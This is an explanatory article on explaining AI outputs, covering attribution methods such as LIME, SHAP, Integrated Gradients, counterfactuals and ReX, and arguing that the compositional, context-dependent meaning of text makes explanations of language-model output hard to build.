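# Explaining language models: why the meaning of text is hard to break into parts, and what explanations of generated text would need

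## What does it mean to explain a model's output, and how is it done for classifiers?

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep part of the deposit over a scuffed floor, and the chatbot replies with a paragraph that opens "No, scuffs are normal wear". Why did it produce that paragraph and not one that opens with "Yes"? Chen (2024), in *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy*, raises the same question about ChatGPT and points out that people must first settle the philosophical question of what would count as an explanation.

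Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that studies why AI systems give the outputs they do. Early systems were fairly easy to explain. The medical program MYCIN used rules written by people, so an explanation could quote the rule that a bacterium with a certain stain and shape is probably *Neisseria*. Most current systems are neural networks, which learn from examples and store what they learn as numbers that nobody wrote. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a small network trained to predict law students' grades from three facts, and even that network had 941 such numbers. A commercial chatbot has billions, and listing them would not explain its outputs.

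Most explanation methods for neural networks were developed for classifiers. A *classifier* is a model that assigns an input one label from a fixed set, usually with a score for each label. Spam filters are classifiers, as are programs that sort brain scans into "tumour" and "no tumour".

A chatbot runs on a *language model*, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A *token* is a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes as one item. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as predicting the next word or character of a document or, equivalently, assigning a probability to any text. They are equivalent because multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text.

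Given the tenant's question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.7 for "No", 0.2 for "It" and 0.04 for "Yes". The software then draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the question and the *generated prefix*, the part of the answer written so far. A single step therefore closely resembles classification, with the vocabulary as the set of labels. The finished paragraph is unlike a classifier's output because it comes from a hundred or more such steps, and another run might have drawn "Yes".

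### One output or the whole model

Researchers call an explanation of why a model gave a particular output *local*, and an explanation of how the model generally behaves *global*. A good local explanation can be a poor global one, and vice versa.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs they picked, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing which parts of each photograph had led to the prediction, and three did afterward. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12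 to 25.

Each highlighted photograph was a local explanation, and the students themselves drew the global conclusion that the model detects snow. That inference needs well-chosen cases, because a feature that matters in one photograph may not matter across the collection, and vice versa. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure that picks a small set of cases whose explanations together cover the features the model uses most widely.

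The husky example also shows the difference between two properties that people easily confuse. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. An explanation that highlighted the animal's muzzle and ears would have been highly plausible, because a person would look there, but unfaithful. The faithful explanation highlights the patch of snow, even though snow seems an absurd reason.

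*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Its example is a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations to put a model's decision into words. The generator's explanations will sound right, but nothing in its training ties them to what the model did. When an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats pursuing plausibility for its own sake as an ethical issue.

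Faithfulness is much harder to check. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

### Scores for the parts of an input

The most common kind of explanation is an *attribution*, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Three methods for computing attributions dominate the literature, and a very small example can show how they differ.

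Suppose a classifier reads a patient's record, which lists headache and sneezing, and returns a score for "flu". The score is 0.9 with both symptoms, 0.4 with headache alone, 0.3 with sneezing alone and 0.1 with neither. (The flu example comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, but the numbers are invented.) How much of the 0.9 is due to the headache?

**LIME**, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method behind the highlighted huskies. It treats the classifier as a black box and proceeds by *perturbation*: it deliberately changes the input to see how the output responds. It makes many altered copies of the record, each with some items missing, and collects the classifier's score for every copy. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with distance from the original. Then it fits a simple model, normally a weighted sum of the items present, to those scores. In symbols,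 LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is a candidate from the family $G$ of simple models, and $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness to the input $x$. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the classifier's scores under that weighting, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. For text, this penalty caps the number of words in the explanation.

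With two symptoms there are only four possible records. If the original has a weight of 1, the records with one symptom missing 0.5 each, and the empty record 0.1, the best-fitting sum has a constant of −0.1, a score of 0.54 for headache and 0.44 for sneezing. This gives 0.88 for the full record, close to the true 0.9. It gives −0.1 for the empty record, which is badly off, but LIME gives little weight to errors far from the original. If all four records are weighted equally instead, the scores fall to 0.45 and 0.35. The classifier is the same in both explanations, and the scores differ only because the weights define "nearby" differently.

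On real text, the method can reveal that a classifier relies on words unrelated to the subject. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. Among the most influential words were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the same classifier was 57.3% accurate, not much better than chance.

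"Why Should I Trust You?" also identifies two limits of LIME. If the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, no weighted sum will describe it well there. LIME can't explain behaviour that doesn't depend on removable parts of the input either. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can express the reason.

**The Shapley value** comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Let the symptoms join the record one at a time and credit each with the change in score at the moment it arrives. If headache comes first, it lifts the score from 0.1 to 0.4 and earns 0.3. If it comes second, it lifts the score from 0.3 to 0.9 and earns 0.6. The Shapley value is the average over all orders of arrival, so headache gets 0.45, and by the same reckoning sneezing gets 0.35. For a set $F$ of features the general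 formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change that feature $i$ makes when the features in $S$ are already present. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, the fraction is 1/2 for both possible sets $S$.

The two values add up to 0.8, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They add two requirements: absent features must score zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's score must not fall (consistency). They prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only the Shapley value meets all three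 conditions. LIME is one of these methods, and with its usual weights it breaks local accuracy, consistency or both, which is why its sum came to 0.88 above. Lundberg and Lee also derive the weights under which a LIME-style fit returns the Shapley values exactly.

This is a strong result, but it applies only once somebody has decided what $f(S)$ means, that is, what the classifier outputs when some features are missing. Most classifiers cannot take an input with missing features. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's family of methods, defines $f(S)$ as the expected output given the features that are known. For a patient with a headache and nothing else on file, this is the average score over the patients that the record might describe. In practice the software often replaces missing values with values from other records, as if the features were independent of one another. Twenty features already make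 over a million combinations, so the usual implementations sample some of them.

**Integrated Gradients** uses the network's derivatives instead of deletions, so it needs access to them. An input's gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the input moves slightly, can miss that input's contribution, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. If an output climbs from 0 to 1 as an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards, the gradient at $x=2$ is zero. Scoring by gradient would then give the input no credit for an output that it alone produced.

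Their remedy is to choose a *baseline* $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to the original. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of this path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 between the baseline and the input gives the correct score of 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, usually to within 5%.

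Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline for images. For text, they replace each word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with a vector of zeros. They applied the method to a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need. The method mostly picked out sensible triggers, such as "how many" for a number, but it also revealed "charles" as a trigger for yes-or-no questions, a quirk of the training data.

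The scores satisfy *completeness*, which means they add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. But completeness does not determine how that total is divided. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the input with value 1, because it is the smaller of the two all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value splits the credit evenly. The authors concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

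The straight line is also not the only path from baseline to input that satisfies completeness, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes. The 2017 paper argued that further conditions make the straight line the only right choice. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the earlier paper's uniqueness claims, and offers repaired versions with different axioms. Mathematics can therefore show which method follows from a given list of requirements, but people can still disagree about what belongs on the list.

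### The smallest change that alters the decision

Wachter and colleagues propose giving a rejected loan applicant a *counterfactual explanation* rather than a table of scores, which the applicant may not care for. A counterfactual explanation describes a smallest change to the input that would have changed the output in a stated way. For example, the bank could tell the applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. This requires no understanding of the model's insides, and it gives the applicant something to act on or dispute. Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to offer such explanations voluntarily because they read the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as containing no binding right to an explanation.

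To find one, a computer searches for a new input $x'$ that solves

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first part penalizes any gap between the model's output and the desired output $y'$. The second part, $d$, is the distance between the new input and the old one. The search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the model's output is close enough to $y'$, which gives the nearest input with the desired output.

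Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues used a network that predicts a law student's first-year grade from the student's earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, and asked what would have to change for the prediction to be exactly average. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With plain squared distance, the search barely changed the exam score and cut the grade average to 1.5. After the researchers rescaled each variable by its spread, the search barely changed the grade average (3.0) and cut the exam score to 34. Plain squared distance also produced impossible grade averages, −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, so a usable counterfactual has to be possible as well as close. They recommend a distance that scales each variable by its typical variation and favours changes to few variables over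 small changes to many.

In image recognition, the result of the same search is called an *adversarial perturbation*, a tiny change to a picture, barely visible to a person, that makes a classifier switch labels. It is formally a counterfactual, but it is worthless as an explanation because a camera would not plausibly produce the altered picture.

A counterfactual also gives partial evidence of what a prediction depends on. If the nearest change that improves a Black student's predicted grade includes a change of race, as happened with this network, the prediction depends on race. But a prediction may still depend on race even if the counterfactual leaves race unchanged, because a counterfactual shows only one dependency among many. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, not only the closest.

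### Causes, responsibility and ReX

Counterfactuals can fail to identify causes when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Chen gives the example of someone who walks home in the rain and arrives wet. On the account of causation that goes back to David Hume, the rain caused this because the walker would have stayed dry without it. But if a car also drives through a puddle and soaks the walker, removing either the rain or the car would still leave the walker wet, so Hume's test wrongly implies that neither is a cause.

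The theory of *actual causality*, which the computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, repairs the test by allowing a change of circumstances. Imagine the same walk with no car. In that world the rain makes all the difference, and this qualifies it as a cause in the real one. In 2004 Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the idea into a measure. If $n$ is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome hinges on a given event, then the event's degree of *responsibility* is

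$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

Rain has responsibility 1 when it is the only cause, 1/2 when one car also splashes, and 1/11 when ten cars do. In an election that ends 6–5, each vote for the winner has responsibility 1, because switching any one of them would have changed the result. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before a single vote became decisive, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

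An explanation must meet more conditions than a cause. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses a definition by Halpern that has two main clauses and is relative to a chosen set of situations. Under the *sufficiency* clause, the facts in the explanation must bring about the outcome in every one of those situations. Under the *necessity* clause, in each of those situations where the facts and the outcome both hold, at least one of the facts must be part of an actual cause of the outcome. The explanation must also contain nothing superfluous.

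In the walk example, there can be rain, a car, both or neither. The walker gets wet whenever it rains, with or without a car, so "it rained" satisfies the sufficiency clause. When there is rain and no car, the rain is the cause by itself. When there are both, Halpern's later definition of cause counts them as one joint cause, since both would have to be absent for the walker to stay dry. Rain is part of that joint cause, which is enough to satisfy the necessity clause. "It rained" is therefore a complete explanation, and so is "a car splashed the walker".

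An outcome can have several complete explanations, which matters for images. A classifier may recognise a cat from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Mothilal and colleagues had proposed a stricter necessity clause, under which only the three sets combined would count as an explanation. Chockler and Halpern consider this unreasonable, and their objection seems right.

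In real classifiers, a group of pixels rarely guarantees a label in every possible image, so the definition also has a version in which the clauses need to hold only with high probability. But nearly all people have no brain tumour, so almost any single pixel "guarantees" the label "no tumour" with high probability. The proposed solution is to calculate the probabilities over patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and to require near certainty. An explanation of "no tumour" must then cover all the most likely tumour sites.

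The tool ReX applies a simplified form of this theory. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation of a label as a smallest set of pixels that is sufficient for the classifier to give that label when all the other pixels are replaced by a preset masking value. The definition can omit the necessity clause because masking one pixel does not alter its neighbours. For causally independent parts like these, Chockler and Halpern prove that necessity follows from sufficiency and minimality, provided that some change to the pixels would alter the label.

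Finding an exactly minimal set is computationally hopeless for a picture of ordinary size, so ReX approximates. Take a photograph that a classifier labels "peacock":

1. ReX cuts the picture at random into four rectangles and covers them in different combinations. It feeds the resulting images to the classifier and notes which of them keep the label.
2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility of $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other rectangles that it must cover before covering this one costs the image its label. If the label disappears as soon as the tail is covered, the tail's rectangle scores 1. If either of two rectangles would do, each scores 1/2, like the rain and the car.
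3. It cuts the responsible rectangles into four again and repeats the test, until the pieces hold fewer than ten pixels or all four score the same.
4. It goes through the whole procedure 20 times from different random cuts and averages the results into a map of responsibility.
5. It starts again from a fully covered picture and uncovers pixels, the most responsible first, until the classifier answers "peacock". The uncovered pixels are the explanation. In Chen's account they are pixels of the patterned tail.

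Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on three classifiers and four collections of images. Its explanations took up on average 3 to 4% of the picture for two of the classifiers and 14 to 22% for the third, ViT. In every case they were smaller than those of the rival tools, which included LIME and SHAP, though this measure favors ReX because it is designed to find small explanations. On a collection with human-drawn outlines, slightly more of LIME's explanation than of ReX's fell inside the outlined object for the same classifier (65% against 62%). The responsibility map often has several peaks, so it can also be used to find more than one explanation for the same image. Chockler and colleagues extracted four separate explanations from one picture of a starfish, each sufficient by itself.

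Chockler told Chen that her team wants to bring these techniques to language models but that "we are not there yet". Covering a single "no" can reverse the meaning of a paragraph, whereas a picture of a cat still shows a cat when the background is covered.

### Three choices behind every method

All five approaches compare what the model did with what it would have done on some other input. Anyone making this comparison has to choose the units of the explanation, decide what it means for a unit to be absent or different, and choose the quantity to explain.

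| Method | Units | What replaces a unit | Quantity explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Words, or patches of an image | Nothing (the word goes), or a grey patch | Score of one label |
| SHAP | Input features | Values typical of other inputs | Score of one label, compared with the average score |
| Integrated Gradients | Every number in the input | A baseline, such as black or zero | Score of one label, compared with the baseline's score |
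| Counterfactual explanation | Named variables, such as income | A different realistic value | The switch to another decision |
| ReX | Pixels | A preset masking value | Whether the top label stays the same |

The *explanatory unit* is the kind of part that an explanation refers to. It can differ from what the model computes with. For example, LIME's explanations refer to whole words even when the classifier works with embeddings, because people can read words. But a poor choice of unit spoils the explanation. Chockler and colleagues report that LIME did badly on brain scans because the software that cut the scans into patches drew boundaries with no medical meaning.

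Blacking out part of a photograph removes what was there but also adds a visible black rectangle. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that when researchers alter pixels and the classifier's score drops, the reason may be that the network was never trained on images like the altered one. In that case, the drop doesn't show how important the pixels were.

The *explanation target* is the exact quantity or property of the output that an explanation accounts for. A classifier has few possible targets, but one must be chosen before anyone can explain why the model gave its output. Ribeiro and colleagues gave an image classifier a picture for which its top three labels were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). Each label has its own explanation, which highlights different parts of the picture. The explanation for "electric guitar" showed that the fretboard suggested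 that label.

When the output is a text, there are very many possible targets to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem in 2017 with a system that translated English into German. They explained each output token separately, and found that "und" depended mostly on "and", and "Morgen" on "morning". Applied to the answer to the tenant's question, this method would produce separate sets of scores for "No", "scuffs" and "wear", but none for the advice to contest the deduction.

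## Why is it hard to say which parts of a text carry its meaning?

Suppose a lease contains the clause "The tenant is not liable for normal wear". Covering the word "not" makes the tenant liable. ReX searches a photograph for a small part that can stand in for the whole. Chen notes that this search does not carry over directly to text, because covering part of a text can reverse its meaning.

Covering the word "not" leaves the words around it unchanged, just as covering a patch of an image leaves the surrounding pixels unchanged, but it changes the statement those words make. An attribution needs parts that each contribute something of their own, and it is doubtful whether tokens, words or phrases do.

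### The sentiment of "not good"

In an invented example, a classifier scores the sentiment of a review, with positive numbers for praise and negative ones for complaint. It gives 0 to a review with neither "not" nor "good", −0.2 to one with only "not", 0.8 to one with only "good", and −0.6 to one with both. How much does each word contribute to the −0.6?

The Shapley value averages a word's effect on the score over the orders in which the words can be added. "Not" lowers the score by 0.2 if it comes first and by 1.4 if it comes second, so its value is −0.8. "Good" raises the score by 0.8 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is +0.2. The two values add up to −0.6, the score for "not good", but the value for "good" is misleading. "Not" alone scores −0.2, so adding "good" made this review's score worse. The +0.2 doesn't describe that effect because it averages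 the effect of "good" as praise with its effect as part of a complaint.

The missing piece is the *interaction*, the part of the result that neither word produces by itself:

$$f(\{\text{not},\text{good}\})-f(\{\text{not}\})-f(\{\text{good}\})+f(\varnothing)=-0.6+0.2-0.8+0=-1.2$$

This is larger than the effect of either word alone. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, show that a feature's Shapley value is its own effect plus half of its interaction with every other feature. The value is therefore −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8 for "not" and 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for "good". Other methods can divide the interaction differently. In their example of the function $x_1+x_1x_2^2$, the Shapley value gives each variable half of the joint term $x_1x_2^2$, while Integrated Gradients gives a third of it to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$.

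The same thing happens in "Her acting never fails to impress", the running example in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025). Methods that score words one at a time attribute the praise to "never" and "fails", which usually signal a complaint.

Instead of scoring words, one can look for the words that suffice for the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) defines a minimal sufficient subset as a group of words that leads the model to the same prediction without the rest of the text, and that no longer does so if any word is removed. It is the textual counterpart of the pixels that ReX uncovers. If the classifier labels every review with a score below 0 as negative, "not" suffices for the label because it scores −0.2 alone, while "good" does not suffice. The complete explanation of the negative label is then "not", which gives the reader almost no information, since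 the word also appears in praise such as "could not put it down". If the explanation has to account for the score of −0.6 instead of the label, "not" no longer suffices, and the explanation becomes "not good".

Camburu also describes a two-stage model whose explanation includes "not" but leaves out "good", even though the score depends on both. The first stage picks words from the review, and the second sets the score using only those words. Developers like this design because the picked words look like a built-in explanation. In her example, when the first stage finds "not good", it passes on only "not", which the second stage scores as −0.8. The explanation shows only "not", but if "good" had been missing, the first stage would have passed on nothing and the score would have been 0.

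Scores and sufficient subsets can also disagree when the model's rules are fully known. Another of Camburu's toy models returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". It gives 0.9 to "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." The minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", so "nice" gets about three times the credit of "very", even though the first rule already applies and the rule for "nice" is never used. Camburu accepts both explanations as correct, because the Shapley value averages over versions of the review with words missing, while the sufficient subset describes the review as it stands.

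The subset is surely the better answer for someone who asks why this review scored 0.9. It does worse on a review of a beer with an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste. The model adds up the three verdicts, and the smell and the taste cancel out, so the minimal subset includes only the words about the appearance.

### Words that work together

The obvious fix is to treat "not good" as one unit. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives the example of a long film review whose verdict is in the phrase "very little positive". One method, Grad-ELLM, marks the whole phrase. Others tend to mark "positive" or a word near it, but "positive" by itself suggests a favorable review.

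Sometimes the words that belong together are in different sentences. In a standard task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In Camburu's example, if a woman is walking her dog in the park, then a person is in the park. This follows partly because a woman is a person, so the natural unit is the pair "woman" and "person". For this kind of task, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* tests explanations built from single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer stretches of text.

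Scoring groups of words is harder than scoring single words because there are so many groups. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and older methods that check every combination can handle only about 20 words. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, can handle about 1,000. It assumes that only a few combinations matter and that most of those involve fewer than five words. It masks many different selections of words, records the model's output each time, and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to identify the influential combinations. On long inputs, its explanations predicted the model's output on masked texts up to 20% better than scores for single parts did.

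Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, an altered version of the trolley problem. In the original puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. Asked whether it is true or false that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that four words contributed to it in combination: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever".

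Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may have learned the original puzzle too well. That interpretation is plausible and more informative than the word "trolley", but they supplied it themselves. The method outputs four words and a negative number, and someone still has to work out what the words did together.

### Why language does not add up

*Compositionality* is the long-standing principle in philosophy and linguistics that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. The principle seems to provide the parts that explanations need. The most common argument for it, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), is that people understand sentences that are new to them, which they could hardly do unless they worked out the meaning from familiar words and rules.

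The logician Richard Montague gave the principle a mathematical form in 1970. Let $m$ assign a meaning to every expression, and let $F$ be a rule of grammar that combines the expressions $e_1,\dots,e_k$ into a longer one. Then there must be an operation $G$ on meanings such that

$$m\bigl(F(e_1,\dots,e_k)\bigr)=G\bigl(m(e_1),\dots,m(e_k)\bigr)$$

$G$ need not be addition, but attributions such as Shapley values present an output as a sum of contributions. Gottlob Frege, whose logic is an early model of a compositional language, treated "conquered" as a function that takes two objects and returns true or false. It returns true for Caesar and Gaul, and false for Cicero and Gaul. "Not" is also a function, which turns true into false. Asking how much of "not good" comes from "not" is therefore like asking how much of −5 comes from the minus sign. Baniecki and colleagues encounter this case in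 a small network that adds whole numbers. They point out that a minus sign should have no effect of its own until the number after it is known.

According to the principle, meaning also depends on structure, which a list of scores for individual words leaves out. "Caesar conquered Gaul" and "Gaul conquered Caesar" contain the same three words but mean different things. "Big dogs and cats" has two meanings with the same words in the same order, depending on whether the cats are big too.

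Camburu gives a numerical example. A toy model rates the smell of a beer by attaching each judgement in a review to the nearest aspect of the beer. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" it returns −0.3, entirely because of "peculiar". The Shapley values are −0.29 for "smell", +0.26 for "Tastes", −0.14 for "horrible" and −0.13 for "peculiar". "Tastes" therefore appears twice as important as "peculiar", the actual complaint about the smell. This happens because removing "Tastes" attaches "horrible" to "smell", which lowers the score to −1. The value for "Tastes" measures the effect of keeping "horrible" separate from "smell", which is a fact about the structure of the sentence.

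### Tokens, words and phrases

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* points out that the principle of compositionality does not specify what the parts are. "Sleeps" can be one part or two, "sleep" and the present tense. The fixed phrase "a lot of" can also count as one part, although it has three words. Idioms are a more extreme case. If a model read "kicked the bucket" and concluded that somebody had died, separate scores for "kicked" and "bucket" would not explain why. The linguist Ray Jackendoff estimated that English has about 25,000 idioms.

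Language models cut text in yet other places. They split it into tokens, which depend mostly on which strings of letters are common, so a boundary can fall in the middle of a word. When Baniecki and colleagues looked for interactions in a medical prompt to Google's Gemma 3, one that stood out was between "class" and "ify", which in effect showed that the two tokens form one word. A model that matches captions to photographs split "hydrant" into "hydr" and "ant", and a reader could mistake a score for the second token for a score for the insect.

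Other interactions were more informative. In a question about a vegan recipe, the method linked "honey" with "butter" and "is" with "vegan". But a list of interactions mixes these links with ones that only rejoin the pieces of a split word. Baniecki and colleagues also describe their work on language models as a showcase of a few prompts.

Software can rejoin the tokens of an English word because spaces mark where words begin and end. Chinese is written without these spaces, so a program must first decide what the words are. In *An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity*, Shi, Du and Fan (2020) used such a program to explain a sentiment classifier for Chinese reviews. They argue that words which depend on each other should be kept or removed together, as neighbouring patches of an object are in an image. Their version of LIME fitted the classifier better than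 the original on 98.4% of 1,000 test reviews. But they also replaced LIME's weighted sum with a non-linear model, so the result does not show how much grouping words helped.

### Meaning that comes from elsewhere

Frege also wrote, in 1884, that words have meaning only within a complete sentence. People learn "four" from sentences such as "Jupiter has four moons", not by encountering the number on its own. This *context principle* seems to conflict with compositionality, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes readings on which both are true, since parts and wholes can each determine the meaning of the other. Those readings don't help with attribution, because if what "good" contributes depends on the sentence, it has no contribution of its own to report.

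A single sentence is also often too little context to determine what a word means. The linguist Barbara Partee compared two reports. "I dropped ten marbles and found all but one of them" can be followed by "It is probably under the sofa". After "I dropped ten marbles and found nine of them", the same continuation sounds odd. Both reports describe one missing marble, but only the first contains a word, "one", that "it" can refer back to. The meaning of "it" therefore depends on the wording of an earlier sentence as well as on the facts.

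Chess players also depend on earlier text when they read a move. "Nb5" records that a knight moves to the square b5, but if the player has two knights, only a reader who has followed the game knows which one could make the move. (If both could, standard notation adds where the knight started.) Similarly, if the tenant's next message to the chatbot is "And the carpet?", it is a question about deposits only because of the previous message.

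*Compositionality in Language*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the meaning of a sentence in a compositional language cannot depend directly on earlier conversation or on the speaker's intentions. Philosophers who defend compositionality therefore have to account for these influences in another way. The philosopher Charles Travis imagined a brown maple leaf that someone has painted green. "This leaf is green" seems true when the speaker is sorting leaves for decoration and false when the speaker is identifying the species. Some defenders reply that the sentence is true both times but misleading the second time. Others hold that the meaning of "green" changes with the occasion. On the second view, a score for "green" includes the effect of the conversation's purpose without showing it.

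Implied meaning is even harder to assign to particular words. Suppose the tenant asks the landlord whether the flat was clean, and the landlord answers, "The windows were clean." The landlord is complaining about the rest of the flat, but the complaint comes from what the answer leaves out, and an attribution can score only the words that are there. Philosophers who defend compositionality do not claim that it covers implications of this sort. Tone is also hard to trace to single words. In "Lovely, another scuffed floor", the rest of the sentence makes "lovely" a complaint, and a reply can be condescending throughout without containing a condescending word.

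### One token, many concepts

An attribution can identify the right word without showing which property of the word mattered. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the argument "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal." Suppose a model completes it correctly and "Socrates" gets a high score. The score would be the same whether the model responded to that particular word, to the fact that it is somebody's name, to its role as a placeholder in a logical pattern, where "Plato" would have worked as well, or even to its capital letter.

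Zhang and Wang conclude that an explanation is meaningful only if the mapping from concepts to units is *injective*, meaning that no two concepts share a unit. Tokens don't meet this condition because one token takes part in many unrelated concepts at once. An image patch comes closer to meeting it. If a patch shows a dog's ear, the model may have used its shape, its colour, its texture or the fact that it is an ear, but these concepts are few and closely related. Single neurons don't meet the condition for much the same reason as tokens, so Zhang and Wang turn to features that a second network learns from the model's internal state.

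Using a longer unit helped with "not good" because it kept together words that work together. But it makes this problem worse, because a phrase can carry more concepts than a word, and it is then harder to tell which concept mattered.

This requirement is too strict to apply to every explanation, though. Whether two concepts share a unit depends on which concepts are on the list, and Zhang and Wang themselves apply the condition to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. Someone who only wants to know whether a model relied on the applicant's name or on their income can learn that from tokens. The readings of "Socrates" can also be tested. Replacing it with "Plato" would show whether the particular name matters, and replacing it with "socrates" would show whether the capital letter does. The example does show that a token's score alone is not enough to distinguish these readings.

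### How far the contrast with images holds

Zhang and Wang call image patches only a partial success, and only for models that do no complex reasoning. Kang and colleagues showed a model a picture that it described as "A dog playing with a basketball." Together, the patches showing the dog and those showing the ball contributed much more to this description than the sum of their separate effects. Different parts of the dog contributed less together than the sum of their separate effects, because each repeated what the others showed.

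Some images work like sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses road signs to discuss whether compositionality extends beyond language. A no-left-turn sign is an arrow under a red circle with a diagonal bar, and covering the circle and bar removes a "not". The important difference is therefore between inputs whose parts mostly repeat or add to one another's evidence and inputs in which one part changes what another does. Photographs of animals are largely of the first kind, but so is a long film review that makes the same complaint ten times.

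This is why single words are often enough to explain simple text classification. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined depended on words like "Posting", and a list of words revealed this. *DMDIntel* (2026) compares several attribution methods on a negative sentence and a hateful one. For one model, SHAP ranked "trash" first in the negative sentence, which would satisfy most readers. But SHAP also favoured neutral words such as "conference" and "scheduled" over "unable", which the paper counts among the correct answers. Two sentences are little evidence, so the SPEX results are a better guide. If combinations of words improve the fit by at most about 20%, scores for single words already capture most of what the richer explanations do, at least on film reviews and questions about short passages.

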